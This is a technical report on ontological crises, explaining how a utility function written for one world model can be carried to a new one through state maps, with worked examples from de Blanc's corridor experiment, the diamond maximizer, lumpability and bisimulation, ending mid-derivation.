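# Translating a utility function to a new world model by mapping its states onto the old ones

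## What is the problem, and how would a map between states solve it?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose, it uses a world model and a utility function. The world model, or ontology, is the set of states the agent uses to describe its environment, with rules for how actions change the state and what the agent observes in each one. The utility function gives every state a number, higher for better. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible state by its probability and adding up the products. It prefers the action with the highest expected utility.

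A utility function takes only the states of one model as inputs. If the agent adopts a different model with different states, its utility function is no longer defined over the states of the world as the agent now understands it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His first example is an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent calculates temperature from the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all, it is unclear what the agent should keep constant.

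Designers could prevent the crisis by fixing the model for good, but an agent that cannot revise its model would not be very powerful. They could also define the goal over sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes, but de Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, not the readings. He instead considered the case where programmers write a utility function by hand, over a model they understand, and the agent then moves to another model. He expected that in practice an agent would spread its belief over many models, and that a procedure would translate the utility function to all of them before anyone turned the agent on. Two models are enough to show the difficulty: the old model, O0, over which the programmers wrote the utility function U, and the new model, O1, which the agent now believes.

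### An agent built to make diamond

The usual example in work on AI alignment comes from *Diamond maximizer*, where Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that, given vast computing power, would make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a useful example because its definition looks precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

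A companion article, *Ontology identification*, describes an attempt to build such an agent. The programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so atoms are the basic objects of the agent's world model. Each atom in the model has a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms in the model that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent then runs experiments that reveal the nucleus. Its best model now describes arrangements of protons, neutrons and electrons, and no longer contains type 6.

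A chemist would say that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. The utility rebinding problem is the article's name for the problem of getting an agent to make the same identification, which the counting rule doesn't do by itself. If the agent fails to do this, what happens depends on how the programmers wrote the code. *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around a house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects, so when it receives something else, it throws an error and the robot crashes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed agents whose utility functions contain specifications that the agent must match to structures in a model it learns. If nothing matches, he wrote, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for a match.

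The diamond counter does neither. It looks for carbon, finds none, returns zero, and the agent carries on, which is worse. Suppose the agent puts 99.9% of its belief in nuclear physics. The other 0.1% goes to a strange world in which carbon atoms really are basic and some contrivance, such as a huge classical computer that simulates quantum physics, feeds the agent its nuclear-looking readings. Two plans are open to it:

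- Plan A would fill a warehouse with what chemists call diamond if nuclear physics is true, and would make 10 units of basic-carbon diamond in the strange world.
- Plan B would make nothing if nuclear physics is true, and 12 units in the strange world.

Under nuclear physics, the counter returns zero for both plans. Their expected utilities are therefore 0.001 × 10 = 0.010 and 0.001 × 12 = 0.012, and the agent chooses plan B. Any other constant would add the same amount to both totals and leave their order unchanged. The agent therefore acts as though it had not learned nuclear physics. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent with constant utility over all worlds made of quarks behaves exactly like an agent that gives those worlds no probability.

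Restricting the agent to atomic models does not help, because the simplest atomic explanation of the nuclear experiments would be that a giant computer is simulating them. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe containing that computer.

### Valuing new states through old ones

De Blanc proposes leaving U unchanged and translating its inputs. A state map φ (also called a bridge function) assigns a state of the old model, O0, to each state of the new model, O1. The translated utility, written U∘φ ("U after φ"), then gives each new state s the utility of the old state φ(s), which is U(φ(s)). This lets the agent assign utilities to states of O1, which it could not do with U alone.

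For the diamond maximizer, φ would take a complete arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons and produce a complete arrangement of atoms. It would put an atom of type 6 wherever the new state has a nucleus with six protons, and a bond wherever two nuclei share electrons in the right way. The old counting rule then runs unchanged on the output. This φ ignores neutrons, so it treats all isotopes of carbon alike. Whether it should is a question about value, which defining the map does not settle. Because φ relates whole states of the world rather than single objects, it can be built from a dictionary that matches nuclei to atoms, but it doesn't have to be.

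A map from the old model to the new can leave some new states without a utility and give others more than one, though this direction seems natural because the agent's beliefs moved that way. Let ψ be such a map, and let each new state inherit the utility of whatever old state ψ sends to it. Because a function picks one new state for each old one, three old states leave at least one of four new states without a utility, and at least 999,997 of a million. The map can also send two old states to the same new one. If diamond has utility 10, graphite has utility 4, and ψ sends both to one new state, that state inherits two values, and ψ does not determine which to use.

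A map from new to old has neither defect, because it gives every new state exactly one old state and therefore one utility. Several new states may map to the same old state, as expected when the new model draws finer distinctions. The fibre of an old state is the set of all new states that φ maps to it, and the translated utility is constant on each fibre. An old state may also have an empty fibre, which is not a problem because the agent no longer needs that state's utility.

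So the map takes new states to old ones and carries values in the opposite direction. Jacobs and Zanasi (2018), in *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning*, point to the same reversal in the theory of programming. A program takes a computer's state before it runs to the state after, and it turns any condition on the later state into a condition on the earlier one. The same reversal appears in more recent work on human feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider a person who judges an AI system's behaviour by certain features, and a second, more expressive model with its own features. A map they call a linear ontology translation takes the expressive model's features to the person's. Its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, carries the person's values into the expressive model.

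### When the map gives probabilities

Often no single old state is the right counterpart of a new one. De Blanc therefore made φ stochastic, so that it assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. With n0 old states and n1 new ones, φ is a table of probabilities with n0 rows and n1 columns, and each column adds up to one. The translated utility of a new state is the expected utility of the old states, with each old state's utility weighted by the probability that φ gives it.

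In an invented example, an agent's old model has three states for a lump of material: diamond, with utility 10; graphite, with utility 4 because the agent can make diamond from it; and no carbon, with utility 0. The new model has four states, one in each row of the table.

| New state | Diamond | Graphite | No carbon | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: six-proton nuclei in a perfect lattice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
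| b: six-proton nuclei in a disordered lattice | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 8.2 |
| c: six-proton nuclei that are breaking up | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| d: other nuclei only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

State b, for instance, has utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

Suppose the agent can choose between state b for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of a and a 25% chance of c. Decision theorists call any such distribution over states a lottery, and a certain outcome is a lottery that gives one state all the probability. By translated utility, the gamble is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0, less than b's 8.2, so the agent prefers b. One can also translate the lotteries themselves and value them with the original utility function, as the agent would have done before it changed models. The gamble translates to a 75% chance of diamond, a 12.5% chance of graphite and a 12.5% chance of no carbon, which is worth 7.5 +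 0.5 + 0 = 8.0. State b translates to a 70% chance of diamond and a 30% chance of graphite, which is worth 8.2. Both methods give the same values, so the agent prefers b either way.

They always agree. Write L(s) for the probability that a lottery gives to the new state s, and φ(t | s) for the probability that φ gives to the old state t when the new state is s. The expected translated utility is

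Σₛ L(s) · [ Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t) ] = Σₜ [ Σₛ L(s) · φ(t | s) ] · U(t).

On the left, the agent translates the utilities and then averages them over the lottery. The bracket on the right is the translated lottery, or the lottery's image under φ, and the agent averages the original utilities over it. Both sides add up the same products in a different order. Jacobs and Zanasi prove the equality for functions with values between 0 and 1. Any utility function on finitely many states can be made to fit that range by changing its zero point and unit, which doesn't affect which lottery an agent prefers. In their example, patients have low, medium or high blood pressure with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, and their chances of avoiding a certain disease are 95%, 90% and 85%, respectively. The share of healthy people is 71/80 whether one first works out the distribution of the disease in the population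 or first assigns each blood pressure its chance of good health and then averages.

The translation preserves the agent's old preferences in that the agent ranks any two lotteries over new states exactly as it ranked their images over old states. This is a stronger condition than keeping the order of outcomes that are certain. For example, squaring the translated utilities in the table gives 100, 67.24, 4 and 0, which leaves the four states in the same order. But the gamble would then be worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 4 = 76, more than the 67.24 of state b, so the agent would switch to the gamble. Once φ is fixed, requiring lotteries to keep their ranking determines the translated utility except for the choice of zero and unit.

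The algebra does not determine φ, because it holds for every state map, including absurd ones. If φ sent all four new states to "no carbon", all lotteries would have the same image. The ranking of images would be preserved, but the agent would be indifferent between all its actions. Its utility function would be constant, as in the previous example.

### What makes one map better than another

De Blanc wanted the structure of the two models, meaning how their states behave, to determine φ, regardless of how the states are labeled. In his models, the agent takes one of a fixed set of actions at each step, the environment moves to a state that the agent does not see directly, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For a model with n states, each action has a transition matrix, an n-by-n table in which the column for a given state lists the probabilities of each possible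 next state. The model also has an output matrix, in which the column for each state lists the probabilities of the possible observations in that state. Both models use the same actions and observations, because these belong to the agent's body and not to its beliefs, so the comparison between the models starts from them.

A good φ should respect this behaviour. Start in some new state and pick an action. One route is to let the new model run for a step and then translate the result into old states. The other is to translate first and let the old model run for a step. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) describes the same two routes for simplified copies of decision problems. If both give the same distribution over old states, from every new state and for every action, the map commutes with the dynamics. If the two models also predict the same observations in every new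 state and its translation, φ is a homomorphism. In matrices, with T for transitions and A for outputs, the two conditions are

φT₁ = T₀φ for every action, and A₁ = A₀φ.

The products read from right to left, so φT₁ means "act in the new model, then translate".

*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) states the first condition in terms of fibres, for maps that send each new state to a single old one. The old model's probability of moving to an old state must equal the new model's total probability of moving to the states in that state's fibre. Suppose that in the old model heat turns diamond into graphite with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In a new model (not the one in the table), the fibre of diamond contains two states, d1 and d2, and the fibre of graphite contains two more, g1 and g2. Heating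 d1 leads to g1 with probability 0.4, to g2 with probability 0.5, and back to d1 with probability 0.1. The two graphite states together receive 0.9, so the condition holds at d1. Heating d2 leads to g2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The graphite states then receive 0.6 instead of 0.9, so the condition fails at d2 and φ is not a homomorphism.

The condition matters because agents plan over many steps, while the result about lotteries concerns a single comparison. A theorem in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers many steps. It applies to a map that sends each new state to one old state, reaches every old state, commutes with the dynamics and preserves rewards. Under such a map, any policy that picks actions by looking only at the translated state has the same expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, from a new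 state as from its translation in the old model. The best total that any policy can achieve is also the same. If the reward in a new state is its translated utility, the map automatically preserves rewards, and commuting is the only demanding condition left.

A homomorphism is a demanding condition, though, because the new model must agree with every prediction the old one made about its own states, and an agent usually gives up a model because it predicted badly. De Blanc was optimistic because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other. That argument is reasonable if the old model was roughly right, but it weakens as the old model's errors grow.

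For pairs of models that only nearly match, one needs a measure of the gap. De Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) ).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. At d2, the new model gives graphite and diamond the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the old model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.31 if P is the new model's distribution and about 0.23 if P is the old model's. Because the measure is asymmetric, one has to decide which distribution to treat as the truth and which as the approximation. The divergence is also infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows.

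Whether the proposal works depends on three questions about φ. First, for which pairs of models is there a homomorphism from the new states to the old? Second, when is it unique? Two homomorphisms between the same models can assign different utilities to the same new state, and the agent would need some further reason to pick one. Third, when no exact map exists, how wrong can an agent go by using the nearest approximate map?

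## How did the first formal method build the map, and what did it find?

To find a state map, de Blanc defined a measure of how badly two models simulate each other through a given pair of maps, then used a program to search for the pair that minimised it. He tested the method on one example, in which a corridor modelled as four cells turns out to have five.

The method applies to the finite-state models introduced above, which have one transition matrix for each action and a single output matrix. The two models may have different numbers of states, but they have the same actions and observations, which he called motor symbols and sensor symbols.

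De Blanc set three requirements for φ. First, only the structure of the models should determine it. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning one is a relabelled copy of the other, φ should be an isomorphism. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. An agent has no reason to replace its model with a relabelled copy, but de Blanc kept the second requirement because few people would dispute it and because it is a special case of the third. The third is vague without a definition of "nearly", and most of the method is an attempt to supply one.

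### Simulating each model with the other

An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc introduced a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones. He called it φ⁻¹, although it is a true inverse only when the models match exactly. The translated utility uses only φ, but φ⁻¹ helps test φ, because with maps in both directions, either model can substitute for the other.

To predict what action x does in a new state using only the old model's rules, one can translate the new state into old states with φ, apply x in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form, this round trip is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, where x is a label for the action and not an exponent, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. The opposite round trip, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹, uses the new model to predict the old one and should be close to T₀ˣ. These two conditions are a graded version of bisimulation, a computer science term for a relation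 between two models in which related states behave alike for every action.

Both models share the same observations, so comparing their predictions requires mapping states in only one direction. The old model's prediction of what the agent will observe in a new state is A₀φ, which should be close to A₁. Likewise, A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution, so the KL divergence can measure the gap between a column and its approximation. De Blanc treated the models' own matrices as the truth and the products containing φ or φ⁻¹ as the approximations. With D(P‖Q) now standing for the sum of the divergences over all columns, the quantity to minimise is

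Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in its two output terms, but these products are undefined. A₀ produces an observation, while φ⁻¹ takes an old state as input. In the corridor example, the first product would multiply a five-by-four matrix by a three-by-four one. This report uses the versions given in the paper's text just above the formula.

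If the models are isomorphic, an isomorphism and its inverse bring the total to zero, the lowest possible value, which fits the second requirement. When a model has interchangeable states, other maps can reach zero too. But a good φ can also have a high total. Suppose the old model has one state for a lump of diamond, and the new model has two, for carbon-12 and carbon-13 diamond, which look alike and never turn into each other. Mapping both to "diamond" is an exact homomorphism, but the best φ⁻¹ can only map "diamond" back to each isotope with probability one half. The round trip then predicts that a lump of carbon-12 has an even chance of being carbon-13 a moment later. With natural logarithms, each of the two columns adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the total for every action. The total therefore rises when the new model is more detailed than the old one, as well as when the models disagree.

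In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 forum discussion of the paper, one commenter asked why the author had chosen the KL divergence, since it is not symmetric. The whole sum treats the two models equally, because it stays the same if they trade places along with their maps. But the order inside each term matters. In the corridor, every action has one certain result. The method puts the truth first, so the divergence is infinite only when the approximation gives the actual result zero probability. If the approximation came first, any map that gave even a slight probability to a wrong result would have an infinite divergence, and the program could not distinguish a fair map from a terrible one.

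Counting every column once is a further choice. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (Geiger, 2022) surveys ways to replace a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one, with a smaller chain. Some of these methods "lift" the small chain back to the large set of states, much as φ⁻¹ does, and then compare the result with the original chain by KL divergence. They weight each state by the share of time the original chain spends there in the long run. An agent's model has no such fixed shares, because the time spent in each state depends on what the agent does. Equal weights avoid that problem, but an error in a state the agent will hardly ever visit then counts as much as an error in one where it spends most of its time.

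### A corridor with one more cell than expected

In the old model, the agent stands in a corridor of four cells and can move left or right, staying where it is if it pushes against an end wall. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, and neither. The utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to the other cells. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end. With some stretching, he could accept that it should stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent had believed. Any other answer seemed counterintuitive to him.

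All the matrices in the two models contain only zeros and ones. The old model's matrix for moving right, for example, is as follows.

| Next cell | From old 1 | From old 2 | From old 3 | From old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix for moving left is the mirror image of the one for moving right. The output matrix assigns "left end" to old cell 1, "neither" to old cells 2 and 3, and "right end" to old cell 4. The new model follows the same pattern with five cells, and its middle three are assigned "neither".

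The two maps have 31 free numbers between them. De Blanc searched for good values by hill-climbing, in which the program starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score until it finds no more. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the score even though a better solution exists elsewhere. His program found several local optima, and the best result of 10 runs gave this φ.

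| Old cell | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells map to the old end cells, and the new cells next to the ends map to the old cells next to the ends. The new middle cell, which has no natural counterpart, is split equally between the two old interior cells. The same run gave this φ⁻¹ (some columns in both tables add up to 0.999 because of rounding).

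| New cell | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The KL divergence measures how far the old model's simulation, run through these maps, departs from the new model. When an agent in new cell 1 moves right, φ sends new cell 1 to old cell 1, the old model moves to old cell 2, and φ⁻¹ translates old cell 2 as new cell 2 with probability 0.715. In the new model, the agent is certain to reach new cell 2, so the KL divergence reduces to −ln q, where q is the probability that the round trip gives to the correct cell. Here that is −ln 0.715, or about 0.34. The table gives q for every starting cell.

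| Starting cell | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.715 |
| New 2 | 1 | 0.283 |
| New 3 | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| New 4 | 0.270 | 1 |
| New 5 | 0.715 | 1 |

The predictions are perfect for moves that finish at an end and poor for moves into or out of the middle cell. These ten columns add 5.30 to the total. The eight columns in which the new model simulates the old one add 1.56, and the sensor readings add about 0.02, for a total of 6.88. The program had stopped a little early, because moving the 0.014 that φ⁻¹ assigns to new cell 1 in the column for old cell 2 over to new cell 2 lowers the total to about 6.82.

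φ splits the middle cell, new cell 3, because mapping it to a single old cell gives a higher total divergence. If φ sent new cell 3 wholly to old cell 2, the two models would disagree about a move left, which leads to new cell 2 in the new model but to old cell 1, the left end, in the old one. The divergence would be infinite unless φ⁻¹ sometimes translated the left end as new cell 2, where the sensor reads "neither". The total is lowest, at about 7.27, when φ⁻¹ does this a quarter of the time, which is still worse than the split. The halves in φ therefore come from the penalty on ruling out the truth and are not evidence that the agent is unsure where it is.

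De Blanc also multiplied the two maps together to see how much information survives a translation there and back. He observed that both products are close to the identity matrix, which would return every state to itself. This is a fair description of the trip from old to new and back, where the end cells always return to themselves and the two interior cells do so with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. One entry of that printed matrix, 0.137, must be a misprint, because the printed factors give 0.001 in its place and 0.137 would make the column add up to 1.136. The description is too generous for the trip from new to old and back. New cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours, at 0.360 and 0.355.

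### Moving the goal away from the wall

With the original goal, the translated utility is 1 at new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent goes to the right end. De Blanc noted that this agrees with intuition. The result is weak evidence for the method, however, because the sensor reading alone is enough to identify the goal. Old cell 4 and new cell 5 are the only cells in their models with the reading "right end", so any φ that preserves the sensor readings must map new cell 5, and no other new cell, to old cell 4. The output matrices therefore determine the translated utility without the transition matrices, however φ maps the three cells in between. An agent whose goal was simply to get the reading "right end" would act in the same way, and de Blanc had set out to replace goals defined over sensory input.

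A goal in the interior is a better test. Suppose the programmers had given utility 1 to old cell 3 and 0 to the rest. The sensor cannot distinguish old cell 3 from old cell 2, so they can be told apart only by how they behave. The translated utilities are the third row of φ: 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent values new cell 4 most and new cell 3 about half as much.

Whether that is right depends on why the programmers chose old cell 3. If they wanted the agent to stand next to the right-hand wall, new cell 4 is correct. If they had seen a power socket two steps from the left-hand wall, new cell 3 is correct, and φ gives it half the value it should have. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the four-cell corridor, but they fit different cells in the five-cell one. The matrices contain no information about sockets or the reasons for a goal, so no method that uses only the structure of the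 two models could decide between these readings. New cell 4 is a sensible default, as it is also the closest match in relative position. Old cell 3 is two thirds of the way along its corridor, and new cell 4 is three quarters of the way along its own.

The two utilities, 0.496 and 1, add up to about 1.5, so they cannot be the agent's probabilities for which cell the programmers meant. φ gives a separate probability distribution over the old cells for each new cell, so its columns add up to one but its rows need not. φ⁻¹ maps old cells to new ones, and it matches old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283. Even these probabilities come from minimising simulation error and use no evidence about the programmers' intentions.

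The half value also changes what the agent does. The agent can only move left or right, so it cannot stand still in an interior cell. Under the old model, the best it could do was to alternate between old cell 3 and either neighbour, for an average utility of 0.5 per step. Under the translated utility, alternating between new cells 4 and 5 also averages 0.5, but alternating between new cells 3 and 4 averages about 0.75, so the agent will do that instead.

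This happens to be the best possible behaviour on either reading of the goal, because the available actions don't let the agent spend more than half its time in any one interior cell. If the agent could also stand still, and φ were the same, it would settle in new cell 4 and never visit the socket in new cell 3. The average of 0.75 is also suspicious, because the old goal never allowed a long-run average above 0.5. Part of the apparent gain exists only because φ counts the middle cell as half a success.

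### What the method leaves out

De Blanc did not claim to have solved the problem. He called the method ad hoc and wrote that he wanted to start the discussion of ontological crises, not settle it. Later writers have mostly treated the paper the same way. *What's a good ontology?*, an essay on how to judge and change sets of concepts, calls it a preliminary attempt and says work remains on when a model's answer still holds after the number of its variables changes. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the institute where de Blanc wrote the paper (then called the Singularity Institute), cites him for the idea that agents need explicit mechanisms for handling a change of ontology, but still lists how to identify a goal's ontology within a new world model as an open technical problem. In the 2011 forum discussion, another commenter thought it was too early to look for specific algorithms,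 because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The two readings of old cell 3 give some support to that objection, even in a world of five cells.

The limit de Blanc stated most plainly is that the method is computationally intractable for large models. Each of the two maps has about one entry for every pair of states, one from each model. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so the maps between two such models would have about 2.2 trillion entries in total. The program would have to adjust these by hill-climbing from many random starts, and the best result it found might still not be the best possible. An agent that holds many models at once would need a separate search for each. Geiger reports that a related problem, sorting a chain's states into a fixed number of groups so that the groups best predict a later observation,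 is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This suggests that better programming alone won't remove the difficulty.

Later research has made more progress on measuring how far apart two models are. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) gives an algorithm for the distance between two Markov chains, with theoretical guarantees and numerical tests. Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. This suits a corridor better than the KL divergence does, because only the probability of the exactly correct cell matters in de Blanc's sum, so a prediction that misses by one cell is penalized as much as one that misses by three. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*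 (2026), bisimulation metrics compare states by their immediate rewards and by how similar the states that follow them are, so a near miss can count as a smaller error than a wide one. But the 2024 algorithm is for Markov chains, which have no actions, and a distance between two models does not by itself determine which old state an agent should assign to each new one.

Several of the other gaps follow from the shape of the matrices. If engineers give the robot a camera with a fourth reading, A₁ has four rows and A₀ has three, so the output terms, which compare the two, can't be computed. The transition terms fail in the same way when the robot gains a new motor. Time steps of different lengths are harder to handle. If the new model takes ten steps for every one in the old model, one could compare the old matrix for "right" with the effect of moving right ten times, but the old model has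 no action that corresponds to turning round after the fourth step. Models with continuous states have no finite matrices, which rules out the paper's opening example, the agent that regulates temperature. De Blanc listed all of these as extensions for others to make, along with efficient ways to map larger models that have internal structure.

De Blanc also questioned how he had set up the problem. His agent is uncertain about which model is true and, separately, about which state the world is in according to that model. A single large model could combine these uncertainties, with utilities assigned to only some of its states, and the agent would then have to extend the utility function to the rest. For the corridor, this model would have nine states, four from the short corridor and five from the long one, and the programmers would have assigned utilities to the first four. No action leads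 from one corridor to the other, so the agent could extend the utilities only by judging which cells resemble each other, which is the judgement φ was meant to supply. De Blanc suggested that people might offer a clue, since they also go through ontological crises, and proposed finding out what cognitive algorithms they use to reinterpret their values.

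## When does an exact structure-preserving map exist?

De Blanc's program searched for the best available map between the two corridors. An exact map, or homomorphism, would have made the search unnecessary. Its two conditions are

φT₁ = T₀φ for every action, and A₁ = A₀φ.

The first equation concerns the dynamics, and the second concerns the sensor readings. Each requires two tables to match in every entry. For the corridors, φ has 20 entries, and the equations impose 55 conditions on them: 20 for each of the two actions and 15 for the sensor.

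Deciding whether any such φ exists is easier than running de Blanc's search. The equations are linear in the entries of φ, so linear programming will either find a φ or prove that none exists. De Blanc's sum is harder to minimise because it multiplies the entries of φ by those of φ⁻¹. The size of the models still limits this method, as it did his search.

Neither equation is enough alone. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu) studies maps between Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models of an agent that sees the current state, chooses an action and collects a reward. Its basic maps have to respect the dynamics and the available actions, but not rewards or observations, so every MDP has a map to the trivial one with a single state and a single action. Similarly, if the old world model contains a state that no action leaves,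 such as "the robot is permanently broken", mapping every new state to it satisfies the first equation, and only the sensor readings rule that map out.

### Lumping states together

Probability theorists know the first equation as a condition on Markov chains called lumpability, which Kemeny and Snell set out in a 1960 textbook. If we sort a chain's states into groups and record only which group it is in at each step, the sequence of groups is not always a Markov chain, because the next group may depend on more than the current one. The original chain is lumpable if the sequence of groups is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities don't depend on where the original starts. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*, quote Kemeny and Snell's test: for any two groups, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second.

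A chain from Knill (2011), in *Lecture 33*, describes the weather in the Land of Oz.

| Tomorrow | After rain | After a nice day | After snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose we group rain and snow as "bad weather". The probability of more bad weather is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 after rain and 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 after snow. These are equal, so the grouping passes the test. In the resulting two-state chain, bad weather follows bad weather with probability 3/4 and always follows a nice day. An agent that started with this two-state model could learn to tell rain from snow and still have an exact map from the new model back to the old one.

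Grouping nice days and snow as "no rain" fails the test, because the probability of rain the next day is 1/2 after a nice day and 1/4 after snow. The probability of rain after a rainless day therefore depends on the earlier weather. The first rainless day after rain is equally likely to be nice or snowy, so the probability of rain the next day is 3/8. If the second day is also rainless, it is snowy with probability 4/5, and the probability of rain on the third day falls to 3/10. A two-state model of rain and no rain cannot match both 3/8 and 3/10, because it has only one probability of rain after a rainless day.

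Tian and Kannan also write the test as the matrix equation VUPV = PV. Here P is the chain's transition matrix with a row for each current state, V records which group each state belongs to, and U averages over each group. When this equation holds, UPV is the transition matrix of the smaller chain. Transposing turns P into T₁, V into φ, and UPV into T₀, which gives T₀φ = φT₁. So lumpability is the first homomorphism condition for a single action and a map that sends each new state to a single old state.

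An agent needs more than this, because the grouped chain must also match its old model. If that model had put the probability of bad weather after bad weather at 0.8, rain and snow would still lump together, but the resulting chain would differ from the one over which the programmers defined the utility function. If there are several actions, the same grouping has to pass the test and reproduce the old model's table for every action.

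### Models that behave alike without a map between them

Bisimulation compares the behaviour of states without requiring one model to be a coarser version of the other. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by Milner and Park around 1980 and credits the probabilistic version to Larsen and Skou. The paper defines bisimulation on the states of a single MDP. For every action, two related states must give the same reward and have the same probability of leading into any given class of related states. To compare two models, one can treat their states as belonging to one large model. For world models, observations take the place of rewards.

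Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an algorithm, adapted from Dean and Givan, for finding the coarsest grouping of this kind. It starts with large groups and splits any group whose members behave differently. It runs as follows on the nine cells of the two corridors.

1. Group the cells by sensor reading. This gives the two left ends, the two right ends and the five interior cells.
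2. Split the interior group. A step left takes old cell 2 and new cell 2 to a left end, and a step right takes old cell 3 and new cell 4 to a right end. New cell 3 reaches neither end in one step, so it is now alone.
3. Separate old cell 2 from new cell 2, because a step right leads from new cell 2 to new cell 3 and from old cell 2 to a different group. Old cell 3 and new cell 4 separate for the mirror-image reason.
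4. Separate the end cells, whose neighbours are now in different groups.

Every cell ends up in a group by itself, so no cell of one corridor behaves like any cell of the other. A map that sends each new state to a single old state can be exact only if each new state ends up in the same group as the old state it maps to. So no exact map of this kind exists between the corridors.

Ravindran proved that two MDPs with the same actions have a bisimulation between them exactly when some third MDP is a homomorphic image of both. The third MDP may be coarser than the old model, in which case the old and new models can agree on everything observable even though there is no homomorphism from the new one to the old. For example, the old model might include a lamp behind a wall that one action switches on and another switches off, without affecting anything the agent can sense. The new model has no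 lamp, so it has one state where the old model has two. Both models always predict the same observations, but φ would have to send the same new state to "on" with certainty after the first action and to "off" with certainty after the second, which even a stochastic map can't do.

If the programmers wanted the lamp on, the agent has improved its model without predicting any worse, but has lost its goal. Ravindran found that bisimulation has no advantage over homomorphism for shrinking a single model. But the direction of the map matters when the task is to carry utilities from one model to another.

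Both notions are also fragile. Panangaden and colleagues note that small changes in a system's numbers can break bisimulation. Suppose that in Oz the chance of snow after snow were 0.501 and the chance of a nice day after snow were 0.249. Bad weather would then follow snow with probability 0.751 but follow rain with probability 0.75. Rain and snow would no longer lump together, although an agent would need a very long weather record to notice the difference.

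### An exact map preserves predictions

There is a more basic obstacle than small errors of this kind, and it follows from the two equations in a few lines.

Suppose the agent is in new state s and takes action x, then action y. The new model's prediction for the final sensor reading is A₁T₁ʸT₁ˣ, applied to s. If φ is exact, then:

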